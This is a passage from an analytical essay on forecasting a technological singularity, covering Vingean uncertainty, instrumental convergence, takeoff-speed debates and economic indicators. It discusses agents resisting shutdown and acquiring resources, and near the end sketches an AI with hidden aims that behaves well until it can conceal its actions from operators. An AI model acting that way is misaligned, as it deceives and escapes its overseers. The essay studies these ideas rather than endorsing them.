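With D = 10 years, M = 10 and the event 40 years away, the observer can see 33 years ahead for about the first seven years. After that, the horizon stays at A, and the distance to it shrinks by a year every year. With five years to go, the observer can see only five years ahead, although growth has been steady throughout.

The singularity might not arrive on a single date. If machines gradually took over decisions, as they would in a soft takeoff or in More's Surge, financial markets might go through it years before family life did. Kelly expected something similar. He thought the coming transition was real and would involve "a change in the rules of the game", but that people living through it would find life ordinary. He compared them to a single neuron, which could notice only other neurons slowly gathering while a mind was forming. Even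 so, a gradual transition would not have made earlier forecasts any better, just as Templeton's pre-verbal ancestors acquired language gradually but could not have predicted a sonnet.

If the limit of what people can foresee only moves forward with time, forecasts for 2060 should improve steadily as 2060 approaches, as a weather forecast for Saturday improves during the week. If superhuman minds arrive in 2050 and people cannot foresee what they will do, forecasts for 2060 should stay close to guesswork throughout the 2040s, however much data people collect. The difference between the two cases would be largest for questions that depend on what those minds choose, and might disappear for questions that people can answer without simulating them.

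## Predicting what a smarter mind achieves, 2007 to 2016

In 2007, as in 1998, people were using "singularity" for several different arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people were mashing these arguments together into "Singularity paste". He separated them in "Three Major Singularity Schools", an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), an AI safety group he had helped found. He gave each school a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

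| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Change follows smooth curves, so people can date new technologies fairly precisely | Kurzweil |
| Event horizon | Minds better than ours will make the future different in kind | That future is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can build still smarter ones | The feedback runs away at machine speed and soon produces superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky |

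Yudkowsky thought the schools' core claims supported one another but their strong claims conflicted. For example, someone might extend Moore's law to 2099, past the creation of smarter-than-human AI. If the event horizon school is right, this forecast requires them to outguess a mind smarter than their own, which they can't do. If the intelligence explosion school is right, progress will no longer follow the old curve, because the minds driving it will run on transistors instead of neurons. These two schools also conflict with each other, although Yudkowsky doesn't spell this out. The prediction that an explosion will produce superintelligence before it reaches physical limits is about what happens beyond Vinge's wall.

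The school that extrapolates a curve and the school that sees a wall contradict each other only if the future beyond the wall is "absolutely" unpredictable. Computing might keep getting cheaper on schedule after 2050 while nobody could foresee the politics, and then both schools would be partly right. Vinge's position in 1998, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable", was closer to the core claim than to the strong one. The remaining question is what people can still forecast about a smarter mind, and what they would need to know to do so.

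### Knowing the result but not the moves

Yudkowsky worked on this problem in a series of blog posts in October 2008, mostly using chess. He started from the novelist's problem that Campbell had put to Vinge. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, applies the same problem to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. (Yudkowsky wrote a lot for Arbital, an explanatory website.) Anyone who knew where Deep Blue would move in every position could make those moves and play at least as well. So to build a program that played better than they did, its programmers had to give up the ability to foresee its moves unaided. The principle applies only to games too complicated for perfect play.

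One reader objected that a person could run Deep Blue's program on paper, but doing so would take far too long to count as prediction. The principle is best read as a limit on what people can predict in the time they have.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turns the same reasoning into a general proof that people cannot accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. At most, this shows that nobody can predict all of them, since even a child can predict a grandmaster's next move when only one move is legal. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts could do better than chance.

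In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, because his best guess for either player is the best move he can see himself. His belief that Kasparov is better must therefore be a prediction about the result, that Kasparov will win.

Yudkowsky also imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive. An astronomer predicting the positions of the planets must calculate forward from where they are now, whereas Yudkowsky doesn't need to know where in the city the drive begins. He needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the roads.

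The Elo system puts numbers on this kind of confidence. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A 400-point rating gap gives the stronger player an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and an 800-point gap gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. As the gap widens, a weak spectator knows less about the stronger player's next move but more about the final result. The Arbital article *Vingean uncertainty* gives this combination its name.

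Someone can know more about how a game will end than about the moves that will lead there. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. In each position, a spectator writes down a probability for every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The spectator therefore has the same expectations about both players' next moves, but should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

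Suppose that each turn the spectator gives a total probability of 5 percent to moves that are losing blunders. RandomBlue then has only a 13 percent chance of playing 40 moves without a blunder (0.95 to the 40th power). Deep Blue avoids nearly all blunders because it can tell which moves they are and the spectator can't. The spectator's 5 percent reflected ignorance about Deep Blue, but RandomBlue actually blunders on about 5 percent of its moves.

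A move that the spectator thought unlikely is therefore probably a mistake if RandomBlue makes it. If Deep Blue makes it, the move is probably stronger than the spectator realized, and the spectator should become more confident that Deep Blue will win. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* noted that the result is just as predictable against an opponent who moves at random, because you will win. Unpredictable moves with a predictable result are therefore a sign of intelligence only if the result is the one the player was aiming for.

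### Outside the game

Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had defined winning for it. If the driver secretly planned to rob his passenger, he would use his skill to take them somewhere other than the airport, and a better driver would get there more reliably. An agent's skill makes the result predictable only to people who know what the agent wants. Bostrom's 1998 forecast relied on the builders choosing the machine's goals, and Yudkowsky then disputed that they could.

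Chess also has fixed rules. Arbital points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* says that even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. But nobody has a list of the legal moves in the real world. The same page gives the hypothetical example of a tic-tac-toe machine that uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent.

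A less fanciful example is the air conditioner. People in the eleventh century would have understood cooling a house with river water, but they would not have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they lacked the facts that explain why it works. A mind that knew things we don't might similarly succeed by methods we wouldn't recognise even if we saw the plans.

A smarter mind's methods are harder to predict than its results. An eleventh-century forecaster who expected people to go on disliking heat and to become far better engineers might have guessed that rich people's houses would one day be cool in summer, but could not have guessed that gases used in air conditioners would damage the ozone layer. Side effects come from the method, so someone who can predict only whether an agent will reach its goal knows little about them. This hardly matters in chess, where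 only the result counts, but side effects might be most of what people care about if they share a planet with a superhuman mind.

The chess forecast also depends on a difference in skill between the players. When their ratings are equal (d = 0), the Elo formula gives 0.5, and the spectator can predict neither the moves nor the winner. If several superhuman minds of similar ability wanted incompatible things, people could know exactly what each one wanted and still not know which would get it.

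A large enough handicap can reverse the prediction. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the chess program AlphaZero at about 3,500 Elo and a grandmaster at about 2,500, which would give AlphaZero an expected score of 0.997. A pawn is worth roughly 200 points, so the post estimates that AlphaZero without its queen would play at about 1,500 and lose reliably. This estimate extrapolates a long way from the value of one pawn, and a program trained specially to play from behind might do better. Still, it seems right that predicting a result requires knowing what the agent starts with as well as how clever it is.

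### Goals that most agents would share

People might be able to predict what a superhuman mind would need even if they don't know its goals. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued this in 2008, using microeconomics rather than speculation about machine psychology. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarises his conclusion that a system efficiently pursuing almost any goal would try to become more efficient, protect that goal from changes, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Nobody would have to program these aims in, because each one helps the system achieve its original goal. For example, a system can't make further progress once it has been switched off.

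Bostrom restated the argument in 2012 as the *instrumental convergence thesis* and added technological perfection to the list. *Institutional AI* (2026) illustrates the thesis with a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of π. Such a machine would have reasons to acquire unlimited physical resources and eliminate potential threats, since both would let it calculate more digits.

Here observers know something about the means but not the aim, the reverse of the chess case. Arbital compares this to finding a giant alien machine. An engineer might recognise that its superconducting cables carried power efficiently and conclude that someone intelligent had designed it, without any idea what it was for.

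Bostrom's thesis is that certain things would help an agent with a wide range of goals, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, rejects that inference. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the same objection about self-preservation. An agent might also care about human wishes, so nobody can conclude that it will resist shutdown without knowing its goals and how much weight it gives each.

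Thorstad is right that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. But his example works because we already know a good deal about what he values. The instrumental convergence thesis was meant for a forecaster who doesn't know what an agent values and so can't assume it has scruples. Thorstad's partial answer is that language models already show a good understanding of human morality. That is evidence about the goals of particular machines, so it is a reason to forecast from those goals directly instead of from instrumental convergence.

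Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks how much the thesis predicts about an agent whose goals are completely unknown. He represents the agent's goals by utilities, numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how good it finds each possible outcome, and assumes they are drawn at random without favouring any outcome. The agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes. Staying alive normally gives it at least as wide a range as being destroyed, because a surviving agent can still choose to do nothing. In this idealised model, survival and free information are both useful to nearly every agent.

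But Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what an unknown agent will choose. Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving a 1/9 chance of each of the others. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/12, leaving a 1/12 chance of each of the others. An agent content with every outcome but one would choose the first option, while an agent that wants only one of the ten would choose the second.

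| Agent | Expected utility if it rules out one outcome | Expected utility if it favours one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The first agent wants protection from the single bad outcome, and the second wants a better chance of the single good one. Someone who knows nothing about their goals can't say which option gives more power in the sense that matters. Most real choices probably involve trade-offs like this.

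The prediction becomes stronger when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents in the model would want that power unless they already expected to do very well without it or would lose too much by trying to get it. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence might be relatively uninformative in a world with many powerful rivals, where seeking power is risky. Even if we correctly predict that a machine will gather energy and materials, that isn't enough to predict what it will build with them.

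### Physics and competition

The Effective Altruism Forum post expects physics to make up for some of this ignorance. Any mind that wants to change the world on a large scale will need an energy industry, with equipment to collect energy, carry it and use it. A superintelligence could not beat Carnot's limit on heat engines, which says that an engine running between temperatures T_hot and T_cold, measured from absolute zero, can turn at most this share of its heat into work:

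$$\eta_{max} = 1 - \frac{T_{cold}}{T_{hot}}$$

A heat engine running between 900 and 300 kelvin can be at most 67 percent efficient, whoever designs it. The post concludes that a superintelligence would probably build an energy source that people had at least considered.

The conclusion is less certain than the formula. In 1862, the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated from the energy sources he knew of that the Sun had almost certainly lit the Earth for less than 500 million years. The real figure is about 4.6 billion. He was right that energy is conserved, but he didn't know about nuclear fusion. We can use the laws of physics to rule out perpetual motion in 2100, but not to show that people have already thought of every source of energy.

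The post also cites chess as evidence that superhuman methods look familiar, since AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries. A commenter replied that the lesson changes as games get richer. People can play tic-tac-toe perfectly and mostly follow AlphaZero's chess, but Go is different again, and the real world is far richer than any of these games.

Large systems are sometimes easier to predict than their parts. Yampolskiy cites work by the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Some of these grids have no shortcut for predicting their details, yet a simpler grid can reproduce their large-scale behaviour. Competition might also make a society of superhuman minds easier to predict than its individual members, as Bostrom had suggested in 1998.

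Competition is most useful for forecasting when there are many agents, whereas the desire for power is most predictable when one agent could win everything. The two arguments could therefore cover different futures, but a forecaster would need to know which future was coming to choose between them. Competition also needs shared rules to produce the results economists expect. For example, two companies will probably trade if a court can enforce their contracts, but two armed states might fight.

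### *The Age of Em*

Robin Hanson made the most detailed attempt to use ordinary economics to forecast a world run by artificial minds. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) assumes that the first machines to match the full range of human abilities will be *ems*, short for brain emulations. Engineers would scan a particular person's brain in fine detail and run a model of its cells on a computer. A good enough model would think and behave like that person, even if the engineers didn't understand how the mind worked.

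Much of the book follows from ems being cheap to copy. Today, raising a new workforce takes longer than building a new factory. Ems would remove this limit, and with nearly unlimited copies of good workers competing for jobs, wages would fall until they barely covered the cost of the hardware. Hanson expected the economy to double every month or so. He also expected a typical em to think about a thousand times as fast as a person, and most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand original people.

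An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. With M = 10, the moving-horizon formula from the previous section lets a human observer see only 3.3 months ahead. But a typical em, running at a thousand times human speed, would experience each month as 83 years and those 3.3 months as nearly 280 years. To that em, the economy would be growing more slowly than ours does. People might therefore see a singularity during what the ems running that world considered a rather stagnant period.

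Critics of the book object that it assumes minds will stay human. Economists can predict what ems would do because ems would have roughly the same wants as people and make roughly the same mistakes. In Vinge's terms, ems are only weakly superhuman minds, and his wall required strongly superhuman ones. Hanson assumed this because he thought brains were so tangled that engineers would manage only crude adjustments to them for a long time.

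In one calendar year, an em (an emulated human brain) running at a thousand times human speed would have a thousand years to study its own design, and it would have millions of colleagues. Competition would reward any change that made a worker more productive, including changes that made it less like a person. Hanson thought the age of em might last only a year or two before something else replaced it, and he said little about what that would be. So his detailed forecast goes past the arrival of machines that match people, but stops roughly where Vinge's argument is strongest.

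The book's central condition also looks unlikely to be met, because nobody has emulated a human brain and the most capable AI systems in 2026 are neural networks trained on data. Some of Hanson's reasoning, such as the prediction about wages, would apply to any software that does human work and can be copied cheaply, but the parts that depend on human motives and habits would not.

### Trusting a successor

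A superhuman mind building a smarter one would face the same difficulty as Deep Blue's programmers. It would have to approve the design without knowing what its successor would do. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, of Yudkowsky's institute, took up this problem in a 2015 technical report, "Vingean reflection: Reliable reasoning for self-improving agents" (cited in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), an agent should be able to trust its future self to use its intelligence to pursue the same goals, without predicting exactly what that self will do.

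An obvious approach is for the first agent to try to prove that *every* action the successor takes will be safe, rather than checking a list of actions. If the successor acts only when it has proved an action safe, the first agent just has to show that whatever the successor proves is true.

This runs into a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. He showed that if a formal system strong enough for arithmetic can prove the sentence "if this system can prove P, then P is true", it can also prove P. A system that could prove that sentence for every P could therefore prove that 0 = 1, and would be useless. The first agent can trust a successor that reasons from weaker assumptions than its own, but that is a poor way to build a line of ever more capable machines. Researchers call this problem the *Löbian obstacle*. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes the work on it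 as a search for agents that avoid both inconsistency and excessive conservatism.

Trusting the successor without proof causes a different problem. Imagine an agent that has to press a button once, on any day. On Monday it reasons that it can leave the job to Tuesday's version of itself, which it trusts to get the button pressed. On Tuesday it reasons the same way about Wednesday, and so on each day, so it never presses the button. *Embedded Agency* calls this the procrastination paradox. The positive results it describes cover only limited kinds of agent, such as *satisficers*, which accept any good enough option instead of looking for the best.

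## Whether progress has jumped, 2015 to 2026

How much warning people would get of superhuman minds depends partly on how smoothly technology improves. If each generation of machines is only a little better than the last, people can study the weaker ones before the stronger ones arrive. A leap in some ability far above its trend may leave them dealing with a very capable machine without having lived with a moderately capable one. This part of the dispute is about jumps in quantities, which people can look for in the history of inventions, economic statistics and AI test scores.

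### Jumps measured in years

In 2015, AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, began looking for technologies that had suddenly advanced well beyond their past trends. *Discover* magazine reported that the project was offering $50 to $500 for strong examples and had so far listed two large ones, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in April 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis.

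A 50 percent gain is routine for computer chips and astonishing for bridges, so the researchers measured how many years early each advance came. If a quantity had been growing by r units a year and then went from x₁ to x₂ in Δt years, the size of the jump is

$$J = \frac{x_2 - x_1}{r} - \Delta t$$

In their example, a quantity stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the jump is 95 years.

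*Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) reports 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, including 39 of at least a hundred years. Many came from sparse or erratic records, where a surprising value means little, so Grace judged whether each jump lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. Ten events passed this test with jumps of more than a hundred years.

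| Event | Quantity | Jump (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
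| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Technology does sometimes jump by enormous amounts, but how often is harder to say. About a third of the trends contained a large, clear jump, but the researchers had picked trends that looked likely to have one, so this is more of an upper limit than a typical figure. The average trend had one such jump per thousand years, but these jumps accounted for about 14 percent of all the progress. For AI, the 14 percent is probably a better guide than the rate per year, because a fast-moving field can make a lot of progress in one year.

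### What the jumps had in common

The size of a jump depends on what people expected beforehand. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it 400 years ahead of schedule if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But Grace noticed that the sizes of British warships had grown more like a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. By that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. It lost money for years, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. As with the doomsday equation for population, the hyperbola was a sign that the trend was about to break down.

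Whether progress has jumped also depends on which quantity is measured. Nuclear weapons were a jump of thousands of years of progress in energy per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar. A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, thinks it is a mistake to pick a measure that makes the bomb look ordinary, because the important fact was that physics allowed an explosive about a million times more energy-dense than chemical ones. This seems right for anyone asking what a single bomb could do to a city, though a finance ministry in 1945 might reasonably have cared more about the cost.

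Several of the jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster in small steps after 1903, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles per hour. If it could have crossed the ocean, its speed would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. After 16 years of improvements, the first aeroplane to get across, in 1919, was roughly four times as fast as the best liner.

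The missile's speed was even more constrained. A missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so it must travel at around 7,000 knots to reach the other side. Grace points out that somebody who followed rocket speeds could have seen that rockets were catching up with aeroplanes, and that the record would leap when a rocket became fast enough for the distance. The jump was large, but it made the record only slightly harder to predict.

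Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before its jump and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking, but if it is real, people who see a jump should expect more fast progress.

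Jumps were also more common in features that are useful but not the main point of a technology. Trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. The Paris Gun, for example, fired shells 25 miles up but was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Engineers may have been able to build such a gun for some time but seen no reason to.

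Neither of the two AI trends jumped by ten years. The best chess program was never more than about four years ahead of its trend. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that made deep learning popular, was only a few years ahead in recognising images, though the researchers had just two years of earlier results to compare it with. The study counted only jumps of at least ten years, which is a very high threshold for AI, where a three-year jump would be a shock.

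### Christiano's slow takeoff

In 2018 Paul Christiano, who had disagreed with Felten about growth, made the dispute more precise by defining a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. According to AI Impacts, he expected output to double over an eight-year period before it first doubled within two years. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year, whereas at 3 percent a year it takes 23 years to double.

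"Slow" is a misleading word for this. A simple hyperbola doubles each time the remaining years halve, so it doubles between eight and four years before the end, and first doubles in a single year between two years and one year before the end. Because the four-year doubling finishes before the one-year doubling starts, a world economy following this curve towards infinity would count as a slow takeoff, even though it would reach the singular date only eight years after the four-year doubling began. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Astral Codex Ten's review of later work by the researcher Tom Davidson, makes the same point by comparing such growth to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at every millimetre but still dangerously steep to ski.

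Christiano argued that somebody will build a worse version of a machine before a better one, because it is easier to build, and that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly powerful one would still affect the world almost as much. He expected AI good enough for 50 percent annual growth to arrive before AI good enough for 100 percent, probably by some years. The profit motive strengthens his argument. If someone could raise a huge sum to train an AI that could take over the world, someone else could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that merely transformed it, and made enormous profits in the meantime.

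Most inventions fit this pattern. The biggest exception Christiano could find was nuclear weapons. He concluded that superintelligence would arrive in a world that AI had already transformed. In his view, a fast takeoff means that AI has less effect on the world before superintelligence arrives.

World output may be a poor test of this, however. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a post on the same forum, notes that AI could improve gradually and still have little effect on the economy until it was close to transforming it. Suppose AI produces 0.1 percent of world output and its contribution doubles every six months, while the rest of the economy grows by 3 percent a year. The first one-year doubling of total output begins after about 4.6 years, and in the four years before that, output grows by only 67 percent. Under Christiano's definition this is a fast takeoff, even though AI's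 contribution grew at a steady rate.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In September 2021, Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay almost paragraph by paragraph, and the two then argued about it in a chat that Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI (2021), published that November. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky objects that smooth improvements in design need not have smooth effects. He accepts that people can always find some step that is "continuous on some level", and he does not claim that anything breaks the chain of cause and effect.

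His clearest example is the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in a squash court in Chicago. He says the pile was almost critical "one hour earlier". Neutrons in such a pile split atoms, which release more neutrons. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the one before, a million neutrons will dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 generations. If the ratio is 1.001, they will grow to about 22 billion. The ratio can pass through every value in between, but the reaction dies out if it is below 1 and runs away if it is above 1.

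Yudkowsky expects self-improving AI to have a similar threshold. Christiano wrote that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it was great at it. Yudkowsky agrees but thinks the gap might be a month or an hour.

Yudkowsky also argues from chimpanzees, which he says have at least 95 percent of the human brain's "tech" but far less than 10 percent of our effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful. AI developers work directly on usefulness, so they will find the useful designs earlier and improve them step by step. This fits the finding that jumps are more common in features that are not the main point of a technology. Christiano's answer explains why the chimpanzee case might not apply to AI, but it doesn't show that AI progress will be smooth. Yudkowsky replies that the human brain at least proves that a small change to a mind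 can open up a vast range of abilities at once.

If an AI had hidden aims of its own, a small improvement in its ability to conceal its actions could also change its behaviour completely. It would have a reason to behave well and wait while it could hide only 95 percent of what it was doing from its operators, and a reason to act once it could hide everything. People watching its behaviour would have seen no trend before the change, so this kind of jump would do the most damage to prediction.

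Yudkowsky did not expect any warning from the economy either. He thought regulators and slow institutions would keep early AI from changing much, so growth would continue at around 5 percent a year until a superintelligence killed everyone. Max More had argued in 1998 that slow institutions would make the Surge gradual, but Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence could bypass them.

Christiano pressed him on when exactly AI would overtake people. He argued that if AI's contribution to research grows smoothly, it must at some point equal the human contribution. He guessed that at that point it would take about a year to double, with later doublings coming faster, and asked why AI would overtake people only once its contribution was doubling every ten seconds. But he thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then changed their minds.

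Christiano and Yudkowsky never agreed on a test. Christiano suggested measuring how fast the computing power needed for a given task falls, or how quickly Go programs improve as spending rises. Yudkowsky doubted that either would measure anything important, and said his confident predictions were about what happens after AI has risen above the "turbulence" of its early stages, which makes his view hard to check beforehand. Christiano's view is easier to check, but Yudkowsky fairly objected that after any sudden event, people can look back and find something that resembled a precursor.

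### Signs in the economy

The economist William Nordhaus had meanwhile worked out what an approaching singularity would look like in national statistics. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017), a revision of a 2015 paper, argues that the answer depends on how easily firms can substitute information technology for other inputs. If every product still needs labour and materials, these will become the bottleneck, however fast computers improve. If firms can substitute easily, information technology's share of the economy will grow, and the whole economy will speed up towards the pace of computing.

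Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*. If it is above one, firms respond to a 10 percent fall in an input's relative price by increasing their relative use of it by more than 10 percent, so they spend a larger share of their money on it. In that case, capital eventually does nearly all the producing. If its productivity rises at a steady rate and firms reinvest a fixed share of output, the stock of capital follows the same double exponential as in Kurzweil's law, so Nordhaus's singularity is not a singularity in the mathematical sense. He defines it as the time when economic growth passes 20 percent a year. That is almost exactly the rate of Christiano's four-year doubling, so by the time Nordhaus's singularity begins, Christiano's slow takeoff has begun too.

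In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10 percent a year, growth became explosive after about 70 years. Wages also rose extremely fast, because total income grew far faster than labour's share of it shrank. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post about the 2015 version on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, stresses that growth in this model accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant.

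Nordhaus then looked for six signs of this process in American data.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Elasticity close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s; about 1% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
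| Capital grows faster than output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | It has, mainly through software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Unmeasured gains from computing show up in other industries | No broad acceleration | Negative |

In the simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80 percent. At the recent rate of increase, the share would reach that level in 2100, give or take twenty years. The other positive sign pointed to a date more than a century away. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

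The tests give good evidence that no economic singularity was under way by 2014. They are weaker as forecasts, because Nordhaus extended the two positive trends in straight lines, which cannot reveal an acceleration that has yet to start. Economic data also arrive late and show little of what is happening in laboratories. If Yudkowsky was right about regulation, productivity growth might not pick up before the end.

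Later figures have not changed the result much. Each month, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates indicators based on Nordhaus's six. In July 2026 it found "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* takes Kurzweil's law to imply American growth of at least 3.5 percent a year from about 2002. By 2024, growth had exceeded that rate only in 2004 and 2021, and the 2021 growth was a recovery from the pandemic.

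American productivity may offer another sign of acceleration. According to Fortune (2026), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that it rose by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. Official statisticians had cut their count of the jobs added that year from 584,000 to 181,000, while output had kept growing at a healthy pace. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that in the boom of the late 1990s output itself sped up, to about 5 percent a year. The recent figures look more like the aftermath of the 2009 recession, when measured productivity rose because hours of work fell faster than output. One year's data is not enough to tell which interpretation is right, and even if Brynjolfsson's is, 2.7 percent is far below 20 percent.

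Investors seem to expect more. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and forecasters expected them to roughly double that in 2026. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate that spending on this scale makes sense if a boom would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. This estimate reflects what the firms are betting on, and firms have lost large bets on technology before.

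### Roodman's hyperbola

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) covers a much longer period than the several decades of data Nordhaus used. It fits a growth law to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, with random shocks that let the economy run ahead of the curve or fall behind it. The fit was hyperbolic, and its median date for infinite output was 2047. Roodman did not expect infinite output, but he took the result as a reason to doubt that steady growth of a few percent a year is the natural state of the world economy.

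Nordhaus and Roodman measured different things, though their conclusions seem to contradict each other. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion of Nordhaus's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant points out that Nordhaus builds in more theory about how an economy works, while Roodman fits the trend of a single quantity and is more careful about randomness. Another thinks that periods of acceleration and stagnation tend to persist, which Roodman left out to keep his model simple. Since growth has been sluggish for about forty years, this commenter would make Roodman's date at least 20 to 40 years later, and puts the chance of a singularity by 2100 at probably under 50 percent on economic evidence alone.

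The same commenter suspects that population growth drove most of the historical acceleration. More output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. That loop broke when richer parents began having fewer children, which is also why the doomsday equation failed. Roodman's curve is therefore weak evidence for an explosion unless something restores the loop. AI might, because a richer society can build more machines whether or not it has more children, and if machines can produce new ideas, more output would again lead to more ideas. The long record then adds little, because the case for an explosion depends on whether machines can replace researchers.

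### Thorstad's doubts about acceleration

David Thorstad thinks the evidence for this is too thin. In a 2024 critique, he argues that the singularity hypothesis requires machines' intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate for a long time, through many doublings, and that such a strong claim needs much better support than its advocates have given. He offers several reasons to expect a slowdown. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. Machines need energy and materials. And exponential gains in hardware have often brought only linear gains in what computers can do, as with Felten's chess ratings.

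The strongest evidence that new ideas are getting harder to find comes from computer chips. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb estimated that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling on schedule only because companies kept hiring more researchers.

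But the same figure can also be used to argue that progress could accelerate. The 18-fold increase was spread over about 21 doublings, or about 15 percent per doubling. Suppose machines did the research, and doubling their ability doubled the amount of research done in a year. Each new doubling would need 15 percent more work from a workforce that could do twice as much, so it would take only 0.575 times as long as the last. If the first took two years, all the rest would fit into the next 2.7 years. Progress would keep a constant pace only if the work required doubled each time.

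This shows that an explosion could happen even if ideas get harder to find. Bottlenecks could still prevent one, because machines twice as fast may not do twice as much research if they have to wait for experiments, factories or one another. The reply therefore weakens Thorstad's point about ideas more than his point about bottlenecks. He also seems right that nobody has observed sustained acceleration of this kind in machine intelligence. Researchers have observed a few years of AI progress, and how abrupt it looks depends on how it is measured.

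### A bend and a leap in AI

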